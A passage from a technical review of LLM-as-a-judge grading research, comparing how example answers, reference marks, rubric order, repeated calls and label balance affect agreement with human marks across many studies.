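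Sentences with similar meanings can also deserve different marks. In an early analysis, Huynh and colleagues grouped interview sentences by their embeddings, and sentences about moving toward the grieving friend fell into the same group as sentences about walking away. Both are about distance, but an assessor looking for empathy would mark them very differently.

Retrieval worked much better on short factual answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025) compared five random examples with the five most similar answers to the same question. The table gives the Pearson correlation between GPT-4o's marks and the instructors'.

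| Answers | No examples | Five random | Five similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data structures course | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Computer networks | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| School science | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Similar answers of this kind often deserve the same mark, so the judge can come close to the right mark by following the most similar example. The prompt also contained no reference answer, and Zhao and colleagues point out that an example with full marks can take its place. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the subject matter in the retrieved answers rather than from the judge applying the scale better. Even here, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did slightly better on the networks questions with random examples (0.81) than with retrieved similar ones (0.78), in a sample of 200 answers.

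The Austrian exams fall between these cases. For the final grade, prompting with one retrieved exam gave a QWK of 0.48, four gave 0.47 and seven gave 0.38, while the fixed best, average and worst exams gave 0.46. The researchers doubted the 0.48 result because the same prompt did poorly on several of the criteria that make up the grade.

In *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) used similarity differently, searching for a fixed set of 4 to 16 examples that included pairs of similar answers with different marks. Each example came with a generated explanation of why it had earned its mark and not the one above or below. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this raised QWK from 0.54 to 0.67 on answers about mathematics teaching and from 0.39 to 0.59 on chemistry answers, compared with a plain fixed set. Another method, which searched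 for good examples but not for such pairs, came closer, giving the exact mark 66% of the time on the teaching answers and 76% on chemistry, against 71% and 80% for the new method. The contrasting pairs and their explanations together account for this smaller gain, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Unlike such a pair, an excellent and a poor example differ in nearly every respect, so they don't show which difference loses a mark. But Chu and colleagues used scales of two or three marks. A scale from 1 to 10 has nine boundaries between neighbouring marks, so covering them all would take up to eighteen examples.

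### Scoring one criterion at a time

The largest improvement on the interviews came from a redesigned prompt, which raised QWK from 0.363 to 0.533 on the same scenario. A first call to the model removed filler words and repetition from the transcript. Nine further calls each scored one criterion, using low, medium and high examples chosen for that criterion. An answer with excellent teamwork but little empathy could now be a high example for teamwork and a low example for empathy.

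Huynh and colleagues attribute the gain to scoring the criteria separately, because they think the nine criteria interfere with one another when a judge scores them all at once. But the new prompt also had cleaner transcripts, better-matched examples and descriptions of the points on the scale, and they did not test these changes one by one with this judge.

They did separate two of them when they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the interview marks. Training it on separate criteria lowered QWK from 0.247 to 0.170 with raw transcripts but raised it from 0.257 to 0.316 with cleaned ones. A small trained model may not behave like a large prompted one, but the result is a reason not to credit the separate calls alone.

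*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides more direct evidence that separate calls reduce interference. Sunkavalli audited twelve models as essay markers and measured the halo effect, in which an overall impression of an essay influences the marks for each of its qualities. Scoring each quality in its own call halved the effect. That should make the separate marks more informative, though their total won't necessarily rank the essays better.

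The redesigned prompt takes ten calls per answer, while the original took one. Its results also varied between models and scenarios. Averaged over the four scenarios, QWK was 0.621 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.618 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.466 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.432 for GPT-5. Huynh and colleagues developed the prompt on a Llama model and warn that this may have put the other models at a disadvantage. Even Llama 4 Maverick's QWK ranged from 0.711 on the team conflict to 0.434 on a public dispute involving several people.

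## Chatbot answers scored out of ten: good, poor and both examples

In the interview study, adding a high-scoring example to a low-scoring one helped no more than adding a second low-scoring one. Lail and Markham made a similar comparison on chatbot answers, using a newer judge, GPT-5.4, and a scale from 1 to 10. They counted how often the judge gave the correct answer the top mark, so they measured how well it ranked answers rather than how closely its scores matched human marks.

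### The questions and the examples

The questions came from *RewardBench 2*, a test set that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced in 2025. Lail and Markham used 1,753 of them, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The questions cover factual accuracy, staying on topic, mathematics, following exact formatting instructions, and safety.

Malik and colleagues judged correctness differently in each category. For factual questions, they required two language models to agree on which answers were accurate. For formatting instructions, they used programs to check whether the answers followed them. For mathematics, they took the most common answer among several models' attempts as correct, then checked every item by hand. A wrong answer therefore has a particular fault but may otherwise be well written.

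The judge marked each of the four answers in a separate call, writing a short explanation and then a whole-number score. Lail and Markham counted a question as right only if the correct answer scored higher than the other three. Picking an answer at random would be right 25% of the time.

For the prompts with examples, a program randomly drew another question from the same category. The good example was that question's correct answer, and the poor example was a wrong one. A third prompt included both, and a control prompt used an example from a different category. The program made a new draw for each question, so the results don't depend on one hand-picked pair, unlike those in Kundu and Barbosa's essay test.

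The example comes between the scoring instructions and the new question. A line introduces it as a previously evaluated case, and its question, answer and score out of 10 follow. GPT-5.4, not a person, gave the example that score in an earlier call.

This limits what the judge could learn from the examples. Its own marks only reflect the scale it already uses, so they can't show it that it is too generous, as human marks like those in the interview study can. The poor example could also have a high mark. If GPT-5.4 had given a fluent but wrong answer an 8, the prompt presented it as an answer worth 8, with no sign that it was wrong. Some pairs may have had marks closer to 9 and 8 than to the 10 and 1 in the school-science prompt.

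### One call for each answer

The table gives the share of questions that the judge got right, first with one call per answer and then with the average of eight calls.

| Example in the prompt | One call | Eight calls, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Poor | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| Good and poor | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one call, the poor example alone did best, 2.1 points above the prompt with no example. Using both examples gained 1.1 points over that prompt. But the 95% confidence interval for each result is about 2.1 points either way. For the prompt with no example, it runs from 69.6% to 73.8%, which just reaches the best result in the column.

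All the prompts used essentially the same questions, so a direct comparison is somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, but probably still not precise enough. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran an unchanged judge that compared pairs of answers, and the outcome changed on 21.2% of questions. If a fifth of the questions here switched between right and wrong from one prompt to the next, the difference between two prompts would have an interval of about 2.1 points either way, which is as large as the poor example's lead. That lead is also the biggest of four, so luck is more likely to explain it.

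All four gains use the same run without examples as their baseline, so if that run scored low by chance, every kind of example would look useful. Lail and Markham also tried the prompt without examples at other temperatures, and its accuracy ranged from 71% to 73%. Only the poor example's 73.8% lies outside that range.

An example from another category did exactly as well as a good example from the same category. Lail and Markham take this as evidence that examples help by anchoring the scale rather than by supplying knowledge of the subject. But the two would also do equally well if neither had any effect.

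In mathematics, every kind of example raised accuracy, from 61.2% to between 65.6% and 68.0%. The category has only 183 questions, so the gain amounts to just eight to twelve of them. On formatting instructions, the hardest category, accuracy was 34.0% without an example and between 30.6% and 34.4% with one.

The test could also have missed a real benefit. A scored example is meant to keep the judge's scoring consistent across questions, but Lail and Markham only compared answers to the same question. A judge that is two marks more generous on one question than on another still picks the same winner on each. That inconsistency would matter to someone ranking answers to different questions, and this experiment doesn't show whether examples reduce it.

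### Averaging eight calls

Without any example, averaging eight marks raised accuracy by 9.8 points, more than four times the gain from the poor example. After averaging, the examples made no detectable difference. Lail and Markham write that all the variants lie within 0.2 points of the 81.5% for averaging alone, but in their table the good example is 0.5 points below it. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, since the interval is about 1.8 points either way.

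Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. The number of questions with a tie for the top mark fell from 353 with one call per answer to 77 with eight. Subtracting the ties from the errors gives the number of questions where a wrong answer alone got the top mark.

| Result | One call | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone at the top | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Tie at the top | 20.4% | 4.5% |
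| Wrong answer alone at the top | 7.9% | 14.0% |

Averaging removed ties on about 16% of questions, raising the share of correct winners by about 10 points and the share of wrong winners by 6. Clear winners were slightly less reliable after eight calls than after one (85% correct against 90%), presumably because they now included close questions that had previously ended in ties.

Averaging scores from repeated calls makes ties less common. Suppose the better of two answers gets a 9 in 60% of calls and an 8 in the rest, while the weaker one gets a 9 in 40% and an 8 in the rest. With one call each, they tie 48% of the time and the better answer scores higher 36% of the time. Averaging eight calls each reduces ties to 14% and raises the better answer's share of wins to 72%. The average can fall between whole numbers, so it can reflect a preference too slight to change a typical single score.

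The size of the gain depends heavily on the rule for scoring ties. Malik and colleagues also noticed that judges often give several answers the same mark. Their own scoring gives half a point when the correct answer ties with one other, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one other, this rule would raise the one-call result to 81.9% and the eight-call result to 83.7%, so averaging would add less than 2 points. Some ties surely involved more answers or left out the correct one, so we can't work out the true advantage under that rule from the totals. But a user who needs a single winner, and would otherwise pick at random among tied answers, should expect to gain less than the full 9.8 points.

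Averaging also reduces noise in the marks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges mark answers to 29 questions 50 times. About 45% of the variation in single marks came from differences between calls, and the rest came from differences between questions. Averaging eight independent calls divides the noise variance by eight, which would reduce noise to about 9% of the total variation.

Lail and Markham suggest that the examples stopped helping once scores were averaged because averaging steadies scores better than an example does, which left the examples little to improve. A simpler possibility is that the small gains with one call were mostly chance, in which case there was no reason to expect them to persist after averaging. The results fit both explanations.

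### From one call to eight

Lail and Markham calculated the results for smaller numbers of calls by averaging the first two marks, then the first three, and so on. They did the same for GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, two cheaper versions of the judge. None of these prompts included an example.

| Judge | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls | 5 calls | 6 calls | 7 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
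| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 77.1% | 77.7% | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 68.1% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 71.4% |

For the full model, a second call gave more than half of the total gain, and three calls gave about two-thirds. The weakest model gained the most, and with eight calls it nearly matched a single call to the full model.

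Eight calls to the full model cost only five times as much as one because the service charged for the prompt once. Eight calls to the mini model cost 1.2 times as much as a single call to the full model and scored 7.5 points higher. Adding a good and a poor example to a single call to the full model multiplied its cost by 1.9 and raised its score by 1.1 points.

Lail and Markham also tried to save money by making extra calls to the full model only for answers whose marks varied widely. The mini model first marked every answer eight times, then the full model was called once for answers with steady marks and more often for the others. Limited to an average of two full-model calls per answer, this method scored 74.9%, well below the 79.2% from the mini model's eight calls alone. The variation in an answer's marks was only weakly correlated (−0.13) with whether the judge got the question right,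 so it was a poor guide to where more calls would help.

Averaging eight calls instead of using one raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% even at temperature 0, a gain of 4.6 points. The calls must have varied at that setting, since averaging identical scores changes nothing, and Lail and Markham suggest that small rounding differences in the hardware explain the variation. The gain was about twice as large at temperature 1, where the scores vary more, while the accuracy of a single call hardly depended on temperature. A user who plans to average therefore has a reason to avoid temperature 0.

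### A one-sentence criterion

Averaging several marks for an answer brings its score closer to the judge's typical mark, whether or not that mark is right. If the judge gives a polished but wrong answer 8.6 on average and the correct answer 8.2, averaging more marks makes the wrong answer more likely to score higher. Adding an example marked by the same judge is unlikely to change this, but a better instruction might, because it can tell the judge to look for the fault.

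The standard RewardBench 2 prompt lists several qualities for the judge to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and detail. Lail and Markham added one sentence to this prompt for each category. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the steps and final answer were correct. They fixed the wording before running any experiments, so they could not tune it to the results.

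The criterion raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% with one call and from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight. The 83.6% was the best result from any prompt on the full set of questions. Mathematics improved most with one call, from 61.2% to 73.2%, and gained 4.3 points with eight.

The overall gain of 2.1 points with eight calls is no larger than the poor example's gain with one call, so it calls for the same caution. It has more support, though, because GPT-5.4 mini also gained 2.3 points from the same sentences with eight calls. The poor example barely changed that model's accuracy, which was 79.0% with the example and 79.2% without it.

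Adding a poor example to the criterion made the results worse. With eight calls, the full model fell from 83.6% to 82.6%. The mini model fell from 81.5% to 79.2%, the same as its result with neither the criterion nor the example. The first drop could easily be chance, and the second is only slightly larger than its interval. Neither result gives a reason to add the example.

The criteria might work less well elsewhere, because Malik and colleagues built each category around one kind of fault and the added sentence directed the judge to that fault. For example, a sentence about correct reasoning suits a set in which every wrong answer contains a mathematical error. But a job application can be weak in many ways at once, and a single sentence may not cover them all.

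### Reasoning judges and longer texts

Lail and Markham switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning, so the judge wrote only the short explanation specified in the prompt. A judge that reasons at length before scoring might work out its own standard and need an example less.

In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026), five open models assigned texts to levels of reading difficulty, such as school grades. Including one labelled example for each level in the prompt, or 3 to 13 examples depending on the collection, improved the predictions substantially, while further examples for each level added little. Letting the models reason before they answered also improved the predictions substantially, but these separate gains don't show whether a reasoning judge needs fewer examples. When the models answered immediately, removing the written descriptions of the levels lowered the Spearman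 correlation with the correct levels from 0.598 to 0.465 for one model and from 0.556 to 0.490 for another, which resembles the criterion result.

Labels on examples still influence a model when it reasons. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a DeepSeek model approved or denied requests after reading past cases. The outcomes recorded on those cases shifted its approval rate by 55.1 percentage points with reasoning off and 37.5 with it on. Part of the reduction may have another cause, since reasoning also made the model much less likely to approve requests when it was given no past cases.

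Reasoning may not improve a strong judge's scores much. Apollo Research (2026) had models score records of AI coding sessions in which the researchers had planted failures. Reasoning substantially improved smaller judges, including GPT-5.4 mini, but made almost no difference to the strongest ones. Apollo Research suggests that further reasoning added little because its prompt already required a long written justification. The RewardBench 2 prompt requires only a short explanation.

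Repeated scores from a reasoning judge may also still need averaging. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that compare pairs of answers and found that reasoning made repeated verdicts vary more. The examples made the verdict depend more on which answer came first, which can't happen when the judge marks one answer at a time. None of these studies compared a good example, a poor one and both together with reasoning switched on.

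Lail and Markham's results may not carry over to long texts either, because the question, answer and instructions together averaged about 576 tokens, or a few hundred words. The experiments also covered just one benchmark and one family of models. Both authors work at Composo, which sells AI evaluation. EWOR, a Composo investor, promotes the company's product as a replacement for "unreliable LLM-as-judge" scoring. The paper's main finding, that repeated calls and one extra sentence improve an ordinary judge by 11.9 points, doesn't obviously serve the company's interest. Lail and Markham have also published their code and data.

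### The same examples with different judges

An example that barely helps GPT-5.4 might still help another judge. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether model judges can replace human annotators, varied the number of randomly chosen examples from zero to fifteen on five collections. The effect depended on the model and the collection, but usually changed little beyond three to five examples.

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, used a prompt much closer to one ideal and one poor example. For translations, the prompt included a perfect example marked 5 and a completely incorrect one marked 1. They compared it with eight other prompts, including one with no examples and one that gave the judge a professional role. Four open models gave more than a million marks to translations, summaries, answers to questions and mathematical solutions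 in 27 languages.

The effect of the prompt varied with the judge. Across all the marks, the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation and the choice of prompt 1.2%. The interaction between the two, meaning the differences in a prompt's effect from judge to judge, explained a further 5.6%. In mathematics, the interaction explained 29.7% and the prompt alone 3.6%.

These figures cover all nine prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of the two examples. Some of the largest differences came from translating the instructions into the language of the text, which raised Gemma 3's average mark by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32.

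A narrower comparison is of how much each judge's marks varied between languages. Mehrabi and colleagues took each judge's average mark in each language, then divided the standard deviation of those averages by their mean. A lower figure means more consistent marking across languages. The table shows the results for translations and summaries.

| Judge | No examples | One perfect and one bad example |
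|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.134 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.146 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.173 | 0.181 |

Showing both examples made two judges' scores slightly more even and two judges' scores slightly less even. Only Gemma's change was more than about a tenth of its starting value. Even scores are also not always correct, because one of the translation collections contained machine translations whose quality may have differed between languages.

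Gemma was also unusually harsh when given a basic prompt with no examples. Its scores for answers to questions averaged 2.29 out of 5, although most of the texts were human-written references that should have earned high marks. Adding the two examples brought its scores into the range of the other judges. The other prompts did the same, including those with no examples, so almost any fuller instruction may have been enough.

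On the three datasets with human quality scores, the prompt that described the judge as an expert evaluator agreed best with people, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.483. Its ranking of the answers was closer to the human ranking than that of the prompt that showed a perfect and a bad example.

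## Attaching a mark to a reference answer

Li and colleagues at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group began their study after they added one example of a 4-point answer to a judge's prompt and noticed that the marks of unrelated answers shifted. They then tested how much a judge's marks depend on the score attached to a reference answer, the order of the rubric and the symbols used for the marks.

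In the main tests, the reference answered the same question as the text being marked, so it gave the judge information about the subject as well as a point on the scale. Lail and Markham's poor examples came from other questions, so they could provide only a point on the scale.

### The design

The five judges were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Small 24B and two sizes of Qwen3 (32 billion and 8 billion parameters). They marked answers from 1 to 5 at temperature 0. Two of the test sets, BiGGen Bench with 2,780 answers and FLASK with 2,001, had human marks. Two smaller sets of 320 chatbot answers had none, so GPT-4.1's marks served as the standard.

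The ordinary prompt described each mark from 1 to 5, in that order, and contained no reference answer. BiGGen Bench and FLASK already came with a reference answer worth 5 for each question. For FLASK, Li and colleagues also created reference answers worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. One model wrote an answer to fit the rubric's description of the mark, and another checked whether it did. If it didn't, the models started again. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns in the two roles.

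They measured the effect of each change to the prompt in two ways. The flip rate is the share of answers whose mark changes. The mean absolute deviation is the average size of the change in points, ignoring its direction and counting unchanged marks as zero. Suppose a judge marks five answers with and without a reference:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Answer E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
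| Human mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge, no reference | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge, with reference | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Two of the five marks changed, so the flip rate is 40%. Answer B's mark moved by two points and D's by one, so the mean absolute deviation is 3/5, or 0.6.

### A reference with the top mark

Adding a reference answer marked 5 changed 35% to 49% of the marks, depending on the judge and the test set. Marks from this prompt also had the highest or nearly the highest correlation with human marks of all the prompts.

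These two results are compatible because the flip rate compares the judge only with itself. In the invented example, both changes bring the judge closer to the human marker. Without the reference, B, D and E tie at 5, although the human marker gave them 2, 4 and 5. With the reference, only C and D tie, and the Spearman correlation rises from 0.67 to 0.97 (tied answers share their average rank). Changing a different 40% of the marks could just as easily have made the order worse. A high flip rate shows that a judge is sensitive to the prompt, but finding out whether the new marks are better requires comparing them with human marks.

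Some marks would also have changed without any reference. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran newer judges twice with an identical prompt at temperature 0. On BiGGen Bench, 3% to 19% of the marks differed between runs, depending on the judge. Li and colleagues report no such rerun. Part of their 35% to 49% is probably ordinary variation between runs, but most of it is unlikely to be.

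The human marks also matter here because GPT-4.1 had a reference worth 5 in its prompt when it produced the standard marks. A judge with the same reference might therefore agree more closely with GPT-4.1 without marking any better.

Without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 gave the highest mark, 5, to more than half of the answers on FLASK. Adding a reference answer marked 5 helped by reducing this tendency, probably because ordinary answers compared poorly with a very good one.

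### References marked 1 to 4

By contrast, when the reference had a lower mark, between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give marks close to that one. A reference marked 2, for example, made 2s more common.

The judges' scores generally correlated better with human marks when the reference answer had a higher mark. For GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Mistral, most references, including some with low marks, worked better than no reference. For the two Qwen judges, only references marked 4 or 5 helped. Li and colleagues conclude that if a prompt includes a reference answer, it should be one that earns full marks.

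Severity alone can't explain the lower correlation, because it would leave the order of the answers unchanged. The pull must have shifted some marks more than others or given different answers the same mark.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the mark from the effect of the text. A reference marked 2 was also a worse answer than one marked 5, so it gave the judge less correct material to check against. The references marked 5 also came with the test sets, while language models wrote the others on request. Showing the same text with two different marks would isolate the effect of the number. Some prompts include an earlier score with no example attached, as in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), discussed below.

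### Subject matter and written criteria

There is better evidence about the text of a reference than about its mark. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed the reference, the written criteria or both from a prompt very similar to Li and colleagues' template. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B mark each answer from BiGGen Bench five times at temperature 1, then averaged the marks. The table gives the correlation between these averages and human marks.

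| Prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and criteria | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

The criteria mattered more than the reference for both judges, but each could partly replace the other. A reference added 0.028 for GPT-4o and 0.060 for Llama when the judge had the criteria, and 0.104 and 0.209 when it didn't.

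The larger gains are more relevant to many two-example prompts. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the criteria, the prompt still listed general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, much as the school-science prompt lists accuracy, clarity and completeness. The template for this condition also presented the reference answer without a mark. A good answer to the same question can therefore improve agreement considerably even without a mark.

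Pairwise comparison supports the same point. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open judges chose the better of two answers. They were more accurate on average with a reference than without one, regardless of which leading model had written it. Because the judges gave no marks, the references can't have helped by setting a marking scale.

The benefit of a reference answer depends on whether the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that grading becomes unreliable when the reference conflicts with what the judge model has already learned. For example, a judge that has learned an incorrect fact about astronomy may still mark down a pupil whose answer agrees with the reference.

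The marks stayed almost as repeatable even when their agreement with human marks fell. Yamauchi and colleagues measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when repeated marks are identical and 0 when they match no better than chance. For GPT-4o, removing both the reference and the criteria lowered alpha only from 0.908 to 0.896, but it lowered the correlation with human marks by 0.18. Someone who checked only repeatability would have thought the two prompts about equally good.

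How the marks were collected mattered about as much as the reference did. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.635 when it marked each answer once, choosing the most likely token at every step, and 0.666 for the average of five randomly sampled marks. Using the most common of the five marks gave only 0.647, probably because an answer with five 4s then scores the same as one with three 4s and two 5s.

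### Describing only the top and bottom marks

Yamauchi and colleagues also tested a prompt that described only marks 1 and 5, which is close to giving an ideal and a poor example in words. Of the versions they compared, this one correlated best with human marks, though only slightly better than the version with all five descriptions. Repeatability also stayed high. They suggest that prompt writers reconsider whether they need to describe the intermediate marks.

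This seems to conflict with the interview study, where adding a medium example to a low–high pair raised agreement. But a description can define the middle of a scale in a way that a sample text can't. Suppose the rubric for the question about the seasons gives a 5 to an explanation that covers the height of the sun and the length of the day, and a 1 to one that mentions neither. The judge can work out that an explanation with only one of the two belongs near the middle. It can't work out the middle from the two sample texts in the school-science prompt, because they differ in too many ways.

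The descriptions in BiGGen Bench were also written for individual questions, and the scale had only three marks between the ends, compared with eight on a scale from 1 to 10. The study measured correlation rather than QWK, so it could miss a judge that marked all middling answers too generously. The result is therefore good evidence that end-point descriptions can preserve the order of answers on a short scale, but weaker evidence that they put middling answers at the right mark.

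### The order of the rubric and the names of the marks

Li and colleagues also listed the rubric from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Both kinds of change affected the marks less than references did. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human marks on BiGGen Bench.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Rubric from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters |
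|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.564 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.531 | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.524 | 0.487 | 0.485 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.506 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.511 |

Roman numerals lowered the correlation by 0.015 for DeepSeek and by nearly 0.03 for each Qwen judge, but raised it slightly for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, such as a rubric that starts with the top mark. That order did better with all five judges here, but on FLASK it lowered the correlation for Qwen3-8B and Mistral and made almost no difference for DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B. The gains are too small and uneven to support a general rule.

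The smallest judge, Qwen3-8B, was less stable. On one of the sets of 320 chatbot answers, a random rubric order reduced its correlation with GPT-4.1's marks from 0.664 to 0.514.

A small change in correlation can also hide changes at the top of a ranking. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) showed six open judges the same rubric in ten orders, so that each mark appeared equally often in each position. A judge that ignored position would choose each one 20% of the time. When marking summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the mark listed first 28% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B chose the mark listed last 31% of the time. The preferred position differed between models, so no single order would suit every judge.

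Xu and colleagues then ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, first by the average mark over the ten orders and then by the average of ten marks in the usual order. The two rankings had different top answers on 15% to 41% of prompts, probably in part because changing the order breaks ties. At temperature 0, ten calls with the same prompt mostly give the same whole number, so candidates often tie, while changing the order produces averages that fall between whole numbers.

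In 8 of 12 combinations of judge and test set, averaging scores over different orders of the mark descriptions agreed better with human marks than repeating one order did. The improvement was mainly for judges with a strong bias towards one position. Three random orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit of ten. This method applies only to prompts that list descriptions of the marks, and the school-science prompt doesn't.

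Kim and colleagues tried a more drastic change, reversing the scale so that 1 meant excellent, then converting the marks back. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o mini gave the same mark as before to 70% of answers, compared with 94% when they reran the original prompt. The reversal affected GPT-5.4 much less, with 85% of marks matching, compared with 89% after a rerun. On a scale from 1 to 10, used for chatbot conversations, GPT-5.4 matched its original mark 59% of the time after the reversal and 74% after a rerun. Exact matches are less likely on a longer scale, but the 15-point gap suggests that even this judge's marks depend partly on the numbers themselves, not just the descriptions attached to them.

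Averaging the marks from both directions improved agreement with human marks in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and test set. The averaged mark used two calls and the mark it was compared with used one, so part of the improvement may come from averaging itself.

### An ideal reference beside a poor one

These experiments support including the ideal example in a two-example prompt more than they support including the poor one, provided that the ideal example answers the same question as the texts to be marked. A teacher marking explanations of the seasons can include an excellent explanation of the seasons. The passage about floating ice answers a different question, so neither Li and colleagues' top-mark results nor those of Yamauchi and colleagues apply to it directly.

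The poor example carries more risk because, with DeepSeek-V3 or a Qwen3 judge, a poor answer marked 1 could lower the scores of other answers toward 1. But Li and colleagues never showed a judge a good and a poor reference together. Adding the good one might offset this effect, or the judge might score too many answers near either end of the scale. We can't tell which from their results for single references, since the effect of two examples need not be the sum of their separate effects.

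The interview study gives some reason to expect a better outcome, since a low example helped there with or without a high one. But that judge had scored too generously before, and the low examples were probably only moderately weak. An example from the very bottom of the scale could pull scores down too far.

A teacher could test the effect of the poor example on a few dozen explanations that already have human marks. The judge would mark them with the ideal example alone, then with both, and the teacher would compare each set with the human marks. If the poor example lowers the average mark but leaves the correlation with the human marks unchanged, it has made the judge harsher without improving the ranking. If it also creates more ties among the weaker explanations, the ranking has become less informative, even if the average is closer to the human one.

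## Video question answering: which examples are drawn and how they are labelled

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) varied the share of favourable examples in the prompt of a judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. They also compared several random draws of examples to see how much the results depended on the draw.

### The judge and its examples

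A video model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, was given four or eight frames from each clip and answered a question about it. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared that answer with the correct one, without access to the video, and output Yes or No, whichever word it gave the higher probability. The questions came from the NExT-QA dataset, where correct answers are often phrases, and from MSVD-QA, where they are mostly single words.

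Each example in the prompt had a question, its correct answer, a model's answer and a Yes or No verdict. Ahmad and colleagues drew four sets of four examples at random from NExT-QA's training questions and used the same sets for both collections. One set had one Yes and three Nos, two had two of each, and one had three Yeses and one No.

To check the judge, two people labelled 200 answers from each collection without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on about 85% of the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest. The answers stayed the same whichever examples were in the prompt, so any change in the verdicts came from the judge.

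### Three acceptances out of four

The human consensus accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers. The table compares the judge's verdicts with that consensus. With only two possible verdicts, QWK equals ordinary kappa, and the values here can be calculated from the error counts.

| Collection | Yes and No examples | Judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Kappa |
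|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.357 |
| NExT-QA | 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.168 |
| NExT-QA | 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.301 |
| NExT-QA | 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.195 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 Yes, 3 No | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 0.340 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 0.211 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 0.354 |
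| MSVD-QA | 3 Yes, 1 No | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 0.209 |

When three of the four examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. When the examples were balanced or mostly rejections, the judge's rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate, although 200 answers are too few to rule out that using mostly rejections lowers it by several points.

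A judge can accept answers at close to the human rate and still misjudge many of them. With the first balanced set, the judge was wrong on 82 of the 200 NExT-QA answers, but its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were nearly equal in number. With the same set on MSVD-QA, it was right 63% of the time, no better than if it had accepted every answer. The second balanced set had the same mix of labels but gave a clearly higher kappa on both collections, so the choice of examples seems to matter even when the balance is fixed.

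The evidence for the effect of label balance comes from one mostly-Yes set and one mostly-No set. Using them on two collections doesn't test whether other sets with the same balance would have the same effect. The mostly-Yes set also had a different mix of questions, with two about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets had one about order and two about causes.

Ahmad and colleagues think the question mix is an unlikely explanation, partly because the judge's acceptance rate differed by only about 9 points between types of question. That gap is for the questions being judged, so it doesn't show how much acceptance changes when those types are used as examples in the prompt. Still, swapping one question type among four examples seems unlikely to raise acceptance by 20 to 30 points.

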